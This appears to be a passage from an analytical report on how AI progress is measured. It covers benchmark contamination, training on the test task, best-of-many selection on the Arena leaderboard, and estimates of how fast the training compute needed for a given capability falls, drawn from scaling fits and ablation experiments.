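
If older scores were more inflated than newer ones, contamination has hidden some progress instead of exaggerating it. Suppose the reported scores were 20% for a 2023 system and 75% for a 2025 system. If contamination accounts for 40% of the first score and 5% of the second, the corrected scores are 12% and 71%, and the gain grows from 55 points to 59. This correction is uncertain because the problems Wu and colleagues kept include those whose fixes someone later removed or rewrote, and these may be unusual.

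I think the early rise in SWE-bench Verified scores is good evidence of progress, but a gain of a few points near 80% is not. OpenAI's claim that gains no longer reflect real improvement applies to scores in that higher range, where success depends heavily on faulty problems.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, though it found some contamination there too. No model could reproduce a complete fix. Anthropic still reported a score on the older test for Opus 4.7 but left out problems that showed signs of memorization, according to *SWE Atlas* (2026). That makes the score more trustworthy, but an analyst can't compare it directly with earlier scores that include all 500 problems.

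### Giving every model the same practice

Developers can also train a model for a benchmark without using any of its questions. They might add exam-style questions to the training data, or choose the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt examine how much of the apparent progress this practice explains, though they don't consider it cheating.

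They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters on GSM8K and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. They chose November 2023 as the dividing line because developers' reports from around then began to mention this sort of training. They then fitted this equation to each test:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

Here C is training compute, c is the point at which a model starts to beat random guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at the same training compute. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

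Each model was then trained on the same practice material for three passes and tested again. For MMLU, the material was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' advantage disappeared.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, to help work out what the newer models had learned. Evaluators normally score these by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The researchers also presented them as multiple-choice questions with lettered options, as in MMLU. The table gives the size of the estimated difference between newer and older models, in points.

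| Test | Likeliest continuation | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7 | 0.5 |
| ARC | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Both formats use the same questions, so memorized answers are unlikely to explain the difference. The newer models were better at choosing between lettered options, but they didn't seem to contain more knowledge than older models trained with the same amount of compute.

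The researchers also gave only the older models extra training for the tests. This raised their scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' earlier advantage. The difference disappeared again when both groups received this training.

The practice shrank the improvement since November 2023 in the best scores at each level of compute to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Most of the original improvement therefore did not come from better model designs.

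The adjustment depends on several assumptions:

- The practice is long enough that more of it would no longer help. Otherwise, models that had already practised would keep an advantage.
- Practice after the first stage of training has much the same effect as similar material mixed into that stage.
- The training settings suit old and new models equally well. When the researchers gave the newer models the best learning rate from a search and left the older ones with standard settings, the difference on MMLU was still only half a point.

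The mathematics result has another possible explanation, which is that working through 600,000 problems may teach a model mathematics as well as familiarity with the test. If so, the practice would give the older models the same real improvement that the newer ones already had, and the adjustment would hide that improvement. This is less of a concern for MMLU, where changing the format was enough to remove the newer models' lead.

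The choice of practice material can also change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16% depending on the collection.

Their alternative starts with reinforcement learning on a single solved problem. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and the training rewards it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. On one test, they found that models did about as well on questions held back from this practice as on the questions they had practised.

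Wang and Heckel applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and several versions that other groups had trained further. Those groups' papers reported that their versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. After Wang and Heckel gave every model practice, the lead almost vanished, but a DeepSeek model trained on a stronger model's answers kept an advantage.

Some of the original 27 points may have come from differences in how each group ran the test. The practice is also reinforcement learning on mathematics, the same kind of training that produced several of the improved versions. So the experiment shows that a little training can produce most of the gain, but the gain may still be useful to someone who needs the problems solved.

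### Publishing the best of many versions

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores much like chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there before it released Llama 4. The version Meta made public entered the leaderboard in second place, according to the paper's conference summary.

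As with picking the best of several settings, picking the best of many versions raises the score even if they are all equally good. If each score has a standard error of s, the expected best score is:

expected best = true score + k × s

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, k depends only on how many versions the developer tests. The last column uses a standard error of 10 points, or a 95% interval of about 20 points either way.

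| Versions tested | k | Expected gain from luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

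The paper also simulated larger numbers of versions, but it gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and said the effect fades as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping intervals.

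The operators' figure of 11 points fits the formula if the standard error is about 5 points, half the value in the table. Scores become more precise as each version gets more votes, so the bias from luck is smaller if the developer tests for longer before choosing a version.

LMArena also argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This is partly right, because private versions usually differ in quality. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions and their measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-scoring version will then score about 28 points above the average version. On average, half of that lead is real, and the rest will disappear with new votes.

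The leaderboard's operators had said that they published scores only for models that developers had released. Willison (2025) quotes their later admission that Meta's entry was a version customized to appeal to human voters. They then added the downloadable version as a separate entry. An analyst who attributed the first score to the downloadable model might have dated an ability to the release of a model that lacked it.

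Willison was disappointed that the operators had not addressed the main complaint, that developers could publish only their best score. This gives developers a reason to tune models for the leaderboard and hides how many attempts they needed.

The rules of April 2026 still let developers test several versions privately. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* now requires a model released early on the site to be identical to the later public version. It also marks scores from private testing as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. When recording progress, it is best to wait for those votes and enter the resulting score under the release date. Ideally, that score would count only the new votes, because including the old ones would keep some of the luck from the private test.

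### What unusually high scores reveal about a developer

We can look for benchmarks on which a developer's models do better than their general capability predicts, even if we don't know what the developer trained them on. Ho and colleagues predicted models' benchmark scores with the equation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their predictions were too low for Claude models such as Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, and too high for several Claude models on the image benchmark GeoBench. The errors were reversed for Gemini models. Ho and colleagues called this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on programming and Google DeepMind on images.

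A gap like this can look like months of progress. Suppose a model should score 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 4 but actually scores 75%. The log-odds of those scores are 0.41 and 1.10, a difference of 0.69. Dividing by the slope gives 0.17 capability units, or about four months of progress at 0.55 units a year. Someone who used only this benchmark would overestimate the model's general capability by that amount.

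The gap could come from useful practice, leaked answers, a better scaffold or luck. Leaked answers alone probably don't explain the difference between Claude and Gemini on SWE-bench Verified, because OpenAI found memorized fixes in both model families. Real skill would be a more likely explanation if Claude models also beat their predicted scores on several newer programming tests.

If models start to score higher than predicted on one benchmark only after its questions become public, contamination or targeted training is a likely reason. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that compares benchmarks to look for scores that became inflated after a benchmark's release.

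### When targeted training is a real improvement

Much of AI progress now comes from training aimed at particular tasks. Epoch AI notes that developers have moved from uncurated web text to heavily processed and often artificial data, chosen for the tasks they want models to do. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. Targeted training is a large part of what has made models more useful, so we shouldn't dismiss every gain that comes from it.

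The significance of a gain depends on how far it extends beyond the benchmark. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena conversations in a model's additional training data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the live leaderboard. Either way, the gain is evidence that the model got better at answering a certain type of prompt, not that it became more capable overall.

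An analyst can test how far a gain extends by changing the questions a little at a time:

| Where the new model does better | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only on the original questions | It remembers answers, or the developer tuned it to those questions |
| On new questions in the same format | It has practised the format or learned the skill |
| On new questions in several formats | It has learned the skill |
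| On real work of the same type | It has learned a skill that people can use |

When an older model matches a newer one after a little extra training for the test, it makes sense to record two dates for the score. Suppose a 2023 model scores 45% on an exam as released and 65% after a day of training for it, and a 2024 model scores 65% without that extra training. Users could first get 65% from a released model in 2024, but a developer could have built one that scored as well in 2023.

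## Separating training compute from better methods and data

A model may be better than its predecessor because of a larger training run, better methods, better data or all three. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developers have changed their methods and data over the same period. Software progress, which many papers call algorithmic progress, is any fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether from better methods or better data.

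### A chart of capability against compute

Suppose a developer trains models of several sizes with the same methods and data, then plots their capability scores against training compute on a chart where each step to the right means ten times as much compute. The scores lie on a rising line. A model trained with 10^24 operations scores 50, and every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points.

The developer then finds a better method, and a model trained using it with 10^24 operations scores 55. On the old line, a score of 55 takes about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, so the new method shifts the line left by a factor of 3.2, which is its compute-equivalent gain.

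Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by this gain. The improved model used 10^24 operations but has an effective compute of 3.2 × 10^24 operations. If the developer's next model uses the new method and ten times as much compute, it scores 65. Of the 15 points gained since the first model, 10 come from compute and 5 from the method.

The split is this clean only because the two lines are parallel. Some methods help more in larger training runs, so their compute-equivalent gain depends on where along the line we measure it.

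With real models, analysts usually estimate how much of an improvement came from training compute and attribute the rest to software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists estimate technological progress in much the same way. This method wrongly counts gains from unrecorded training compute, leaked test answers and extra inference compute as software progress.

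### The least compute that reaches a fixed score

The most direct way to measure software progress is to fix a score and track the least compute needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020) did this in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the image-recognition network from 2012, as the fixed score. Their version of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. They trained later networks on the same images and counted the operations each one needed to match that accuracy.

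| Network | Year | Saving from fewer passes through the images | Saving in compute per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used more than twice as much compute per pass as AlexNet but needed an eleventh as many passes. Over seven years, the training compute needed fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 16 months. Hardware following Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient in the same period.

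Small choices affect the estimated saving in training compute. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the estimate would have been 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the newer networks' learning rate fell, which alone often made those networks look two to four times more efficient.

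Outsiders can't retrain the largest language models, so they have to combine published scores with estimates of training compute. The rate of progress they find depends on which model's score they use as the reference. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 14.9 months (a 1.7× reduction per year), compared with 5.9 months for GPT-2 (4.1×) and 6.9 months for Gopher (3.3×).

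The estimate also depends on which developers' models the analyst includes. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tracked the smallest training run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, after correcting for guesses. From January 2023, the compute needed fell 50-fold among ten major developers, and almost 8,000-fold with smaller developers included.

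### The estimate of 60× a year

A much faster rate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI. Its analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and has four steps:

1. Match Epoch AI's estimates of training compute to scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.
2. For each of several score levels, keep only the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them.
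3. Fit a line through those models to find how fast the compute needed was falling.
4. Combine the results for the different levels.

The weighted average was 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60×. The median was only 16×. The two differ so much because a few levels gave extreme results, including one of 30,000× a year. The author also chose the weights by judgement. After considering other evidence, the author expected about 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

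Critics objected that the high average depends on a few inefficient models, especially Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people in the field believe these models' developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods. If such a model is the first to reach some score, the next model of ordinary efficiency to match it looks like a breakthrough. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 about a week later with far less compute, but training methods did not improve that much in a week.

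Removing both models lowers the average to 44× and leaves the median at 16×, so they account for part of the high average but not for the fast pace as a whole. The data also omit models whose training compute is unknown. OpenAI's o1 might have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, in which case Grok 3 would not have been the starting point.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has an even more extreme example of the same problem. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. When Ho and colleagues applied the fixed-score method to ten overlapping ranges of capability, their estimates of the yearly reduction were between 2× and 400×, with a median of about 10×.

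All these figures measure catching up with an existing model, which can be much easier than building the first one. A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI notes that DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, but only because someone had already trained BERT. Since distillation needs a stronger model to copy, the 60× figure is a poor guide to how much of a new record came from software.

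### One formula for 231 language models

The alternative is to fit a single statistical model to systems of all sizes, scores and dates. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues started from a formula for a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. Increasing either one reduces the loss, and the exponents α and β set how quickly it falls. The original version of the formula includes a loss that no model can get below. Ho and colleagues mostly left it out because they could not estimate it precisely from their data and it hardly affected the result.

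To include software progress, they assumed that each parameter and each piece of text becomes more useful at a constant yearly rate:

effective N = N × e^(g_N × t)

effective D = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is time in years. They put these effective quantities into the first formula and estimated the exponents and growth rates together. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates:

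halving time in years = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

The data came from about 200 papers and from 25 evaluations that the researchers ran themselves. The data covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and three collections of test text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. The researchers compared about 90 versions of the formula by how well each predicted the results of models left out of the fit.

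In the preferred version, the parameter term fell by 0.004 a year and had an exponent of 0.068, so g_N = 0.004 / 0.068 = 0.06. For the data term, g_D = 0.036 / 0.040 = 0.90. Together they give a halving time of 0.72 years, or 8.7 months. The published figure of 8.4 months is a median over resampled data.

A halving time of 8.4 months means the compute needed falls 2.7× a year, which later papers usually round to 3×. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year.

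Nearly all of the estimated progress seems to come from learning more from each piece of text, but this split is unreliable. The intervals for both yearly terms include zero, and when one estimate goes up the other goes down, though their combined effect is much more stable. The formula also doesn't separate better text from methods that learn more from the same text.

Extending the trend back to 2014 suggests that by 2023, software improvements had the same effect as multiplying training compute by about 22,000. Training compute itself grew about a millionfold, so it accounts for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. But the 22,000× figure comes from multiplying together many years of estimated progress, and no comparison in the data shows a saving close to that size.

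### The calculation from the Llama families

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with its capability scale, which makes it possible to include newer models and a wider range of tasks. Ho and colleagues describe each model with this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Newer models usually have both more compute and a higher b, so to isolate k, the researchers used families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes with the same recipe. They had enough data for three families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168.

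They then subtracted k × ln(training compute) from the capability of each model that set a record, leaving out distilled models. What remained was b, which rose by 0.297 units a year. A developer who wanted the same gain from compute alone would have to increase it by a factor of:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) = e^1.77 ≈ 6

By this estimate, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year. Using each family's k separately gives very different answers:

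| Family | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2–10× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1–10× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7–50× |

The slope k affects the result in two ways. With a lower k, compute explains less of the improvement, so b has to rise faster, and each unit of b is also worth more compute. Using LLaMA 3.1's slope but keeping the average rise of 0.297 would give only 12×. The result is also sensitive to rounding, since the rounded values in the table's last row give 28× while the paper reports 20×.

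Ho and colleagues don't know why LLaMA 3.1 has such a low slope, and they trust its result less. We can check the estimates against the actual growth of training compute. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year in total. If software contributed 0.297, compute would have to grow 4.5-fold a year to account for the remaining 0.253, which is close to the reported fivefold growth. The LLaMA 3.1 values would require only 3.5-fold growth, which counts slightly against them, though the figures come from different sets of models.

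The researchers also estimated k from all models with known training compute. This gave a slope of 0.22, which implies that the compute needed fell by only 2.7× a year. The slope is probably too high, because it includes some of the gains from newer methods. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gave 20× a year, so using a larger dataset did not settle how fast the compute needed falls.

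The same equation can split the improvement between two particular models. Suppose that a new model used three times as much training compute as its predecessor and is 0.4 units more capable:

| k | Gain from compute | Gain from software | Compute-equivalent gain of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 9.3 |
| 0.168 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 3.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 2.5 |

Compute explains between a third and just over half of the improvement. The compute-equivalent gain is much less certain because it grows exponentially with software's share of the improvement, so it is better to report the split between compute and software in capability units first.

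It is clearer that something other than training compute improved a model when the newer model used less of it. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. It was still 0.56 units more capable, and a larger training run can't explain any of that gain. If capability rises with training compute at a slope of 0.168, GPT-4.5's recipe would have needed at least 28 times as much compute to match GPT-5. But GPT-5 also works through problems before answering, so some of the gain came from inference compute.

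### When better developers choose different amounts of compute

The 2024 formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption is false and could badly distort the result. Developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in smaller experiments, so compute and the quality of methods are probably related.

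If the developers with the best methods also run the largest training runs, a statistical fit attributes some of the effect of their methods to compute and underestimates the rate of software progress. The opposite could happen if a developer with excellent methods can take the lead with a modest training run and sees no reason to pay for a larger one. The fit would then underestimate the effect of compute and overestimate the rate of software progress.

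Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, and set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ.

Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. In experiments that kept the methods fixed, the exponent β was about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the 2024 study. Dividing the yearly fall of 0.036 by 0.37 instead of 0.040 reduces g_D from 0.90 to 0.10, which would mean that models get 10% better at using data each year instead of two and a half times better. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years.

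Whitfill calls this ninefold correction a first pass, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had suggested one such reason in 2024. Most of their models were in a range of compute where exponents as low as theirs and as high as the experiments' predict similar slopes.

A correction that large is also hard to reconcile with direct comparisons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on the exam benchmark MMLU with the same amount of training compute. Epoch AI calculates that this implies progress of 2× to 5× a year, though part of that progress may come from later stages of training that GPT-3 lacked.

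One partial remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each developer. Mertens and colleagues did this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The period term, which measures progress shared by all developers, was 0.69 higher at the end than at the start. This corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 10^(0.69 / 0.79), or 7.5×. Microsoft's models were about 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. After allowing for the developer and period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

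These developer effects remove only lasting differences between companies. If a company improves its methods and enlarges its training runs at the same time, the original problem remains. The shared gain also changes a lot with the choice of models, as we can calculate from the paper's coefficients:

| Models included | Number | Shared gain from the first period to the last |
|---|---|---|
| All | 809 | 7.5× |
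| Major developers | 122 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, smaller training runs | 61 | 1.7× |
| Major developers, larger training runs | 61 | 51× |

The uncertainty is too large to show that the 2.2× and 1.7× gains differ from no progress at all.

Mertens and colleagues found that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, which would be enough to explain the whole rise in score. But GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, and the study leaves out reasoning models, so it doesn't show whether compute still explained most of the performance once those models became the top performers.

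### The range of estimates and the missing data

In February 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI surveyed the published estimates. Estimates for the first stage of training ranged from about 1.1× to 300× a year, including their uncertainty. The table lists the main estimates and Ho's own best guess.

| Source | Method | Yearly fall in compute needed | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Formula for loss | 3× | 1.5–64× |
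| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Llama families | 6× | 2–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ordinary regression | 20× | 7–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Fixed capability | 10× | 2–400× |
| MIRI | Fixed score, then judgement | 20× | 2–200× |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's judgement | 10× | 2–50× |

The intervals differ in kind, and the last two are 80% intervals based on judgement. The first row's interval is wider than the original because it includes updated data.

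A calculation from METR's time horizons gives a result close to the lower estimates. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker first estimated how much a model's time horizon grows with compute when its methods stay the same. They used this to calculate how fast effective compute must have grown to produce the observed trend, then removed the growth in actual compute. This left growth of about 3.5× a year from better methods, with a 95% interval from 1.9× to 37×.

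Ho's guess of 10× a year also implies that DeepSeek-V3's training was about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, since it came out almost six years later. This is puzzling because the two designs are not that different. Better data may explain much of the gain, as Beren Millidge argues in *most algorithmic progress is data progress*. Some of it may also come from a few older methods whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

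The largest gap in the evidence is the amount of compute used for post-training, which developers rarely publish. Post-training includes the reinforcement learning used to make reasoning models. Suppose two models each use 10^25 operations in the first stage of training, and the newer one uses another 10^25 on reinforcement learning. If only the first figure is public, the two models seem to have used the same training compute, and all of the newer model's improvement looks like software progress.

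The 2024 study avoids this error by covering only the first stage, so it misses improvements in post-training. Ho's survey cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3× a year for post-training but did not explain it.

Recent reports use different parts of this range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on government control of AI, gives 3× to 60×. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still used the 8.4-month halving time from 2024.

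The choice matters for laws that apply only above some amount of training compute. If training efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute needed to build a dangerous model falls to a tenth in 2.1 years. At 60× a year, the same drop takes less than seven months.

### Why an average rate seldom gives a date

Suppose that software did not improve for five years except for one advance, exactly halfway through, that made training 32 times more efficient. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from those years would show the compute needed halving every eight months. That is almost the same as the published result for 2012 to 2023, even though all the progress in this example happened on one day. The fit assumes a constant rate, so it can't show whether progress was actually smooth. Experiments with older and newer designs in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest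 that progress was uneven.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress had changed by estimating it separately before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster afterwards in every case, but the difference was large only for 2017. They concluded that their data gave no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but that they could easily have missed a smaller one.

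The analysis by Mertens and colleagues divides time into three periods instead of assuming a constant rate of progress. The shared gain appears between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the second, which ended in June 2024, with no further gain in the third. This might reflect a real burst of progress, but the periods are nine to twelve months long and the estimates are uncertain. The pattern also disappears when the data include only major developers.

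Measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed score comes closer to dating an improvement, because each new low in compute belongs to a particular model. EfficientNet shows that the full 44-fold saving was possible by 2019. But its designers may have combined several new ideas with older ones, and we can't tell from the saving when each idea arose or how much it contributed.

A statistical fit can estimate the effect of a single advance if many models use it and many others don't. The 2024 study included 103 transformers and 127 models of other designs. By adding a term for the transformer, the researchers estimated its compute-equivalent gain at 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to almost two years of average progress. They already knew which models were transformers and when the design had appeared, so they had to estimate only the size of the gain.

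## Tracing gains to particular innovations by experiment

An average rate of software progress doesn't show which innovations produced it. To measure the effect of one innovation, researchers retrain a model without it, an experiment called an ablation. If the complete model reaches a given loss with 100 units of training compute, and the model without the innovation needs 150 to match it, the innovation has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.5×.

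Repeating a leading company's largest training run for every component would cost far too much, so nearly all public ablations use small models.

### Removing one component at a time

The researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* ran a series of ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters:

1. Train the complete modern model and record how its loss falls as compute increases.
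2. Swap one component for an older version and train again, with the same amount of text per parameter.
3. Try several learning rates for each version, since a new component may need a different one.
4. Find the lowest loss that every version reached, which was 5.3.
5. Divide the compute that the older version needed by the compute that the modern one needed.

| Older component | Newer component | Gain |
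|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the signal after each step of the network | Rescaling it before each step | 1.87× |
| SGD, a simple optimizer | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Sinusoidal encoding of word positions | Rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| LayerNorm, a rescaling formula | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Older learning-rate schedules | Cosine schedule | under 1.05× |

Other groups have measured different gains for the same component. For rotary encoding, one estimated 1.7× and another 1.1× to 1.3×. Text length may matter, because rotary encoding is partly meant for long passages and these experiments used passages of only 128 tokens. The researchers also found that papers introducing a method tend to report larger gains than later comparisons do, much as Musgrave and colleagues found in metric learning.

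### Why separate gains don't multiply

The combined gain from several innovations can be much smaller than the product of their separate gains, though analysts often assume that, for example, a 2× gain and a 3× gain make 6× together. One experiment tested this assumption with a "Retro" Transformer, which had four components changed back to older versions. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern model would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

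They found a similar shortfall when they compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, but the measured total gain was 7.9×.

The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might run worse there than in the original Model T, because the modern parts don't suit it. Someone who tested every old part this way would overestimate how much each new part contributed.

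The researchers shrink the separate gains in proportion on a logarithmic scale so that together they match the combined gain. For the Retro comparison, this reduces the 1.87× gain from earlier rescaling to about 1.15×. The rule is a reasonable convention, but the experiment doesn't show that the components contributed in those proportions. The size of the shortfall is also uncertain, because the 1.33× comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while individual training runs gave 2.7×.

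An analyst should ablate the changes both individually and as a group. Adding each new component to the old model also helps, because the effect may differ from that of removing it from the new one.

### An advantage that grows with compute

Some innovations save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. The researchers trained Transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and LSTMs of many sizes, up to about 20 million. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Extrapolating to the compute in use in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a ratio of about 77.

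They fitted this curve to each design:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is training compute, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can get below. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the Transformer's grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in C multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

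Most other innovations showed no such effect. The modern and Retro Transformers had nearly parallel curves, as did Transformers trained with AdamW and SGD.

The second scale-dependent change was a new rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into a larger model. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla team found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates the gain from this correction with a formula for loss, instead of measuring it in new training runs.

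With both scale-dependent changes included, the reconstructed gain for the largest models between 2012 and 2023 is 3,360×. Those two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1,300. The remaining factor of about 2.6 comes from everything else in the reconstruction.

Several of these figures changed after the paper's first version. The first version's 2017 figure comes from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

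| | First version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28× | 7.9× |
| Prediction from multiplying separate gains | 16.66× | 21.7× |
| LSTM to modern Transformer, at a lower loss | 26× | 29× |
| The same, extrapolated to 2017 compute | 91× | 77× |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Share from the two scale-dependent changes | 89% | 88% |

The measured advantages rose slightly, but the total fell by half. Small changes in the fitted curves have a large effect on the total over such a long extrapolation.

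The eight-month halving time published in 2024 implies a gain of 22,000×, about 6.5 times the latest total. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small innovations could explain the difference. The 22,000× estimate may also be wrong.

### How far small experiments can reach

Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, while the paper extends its conclusions to about 10^23. Nobody has trained an LSTM with that much compute, so nobody can check whether the curves keep the same slopes.

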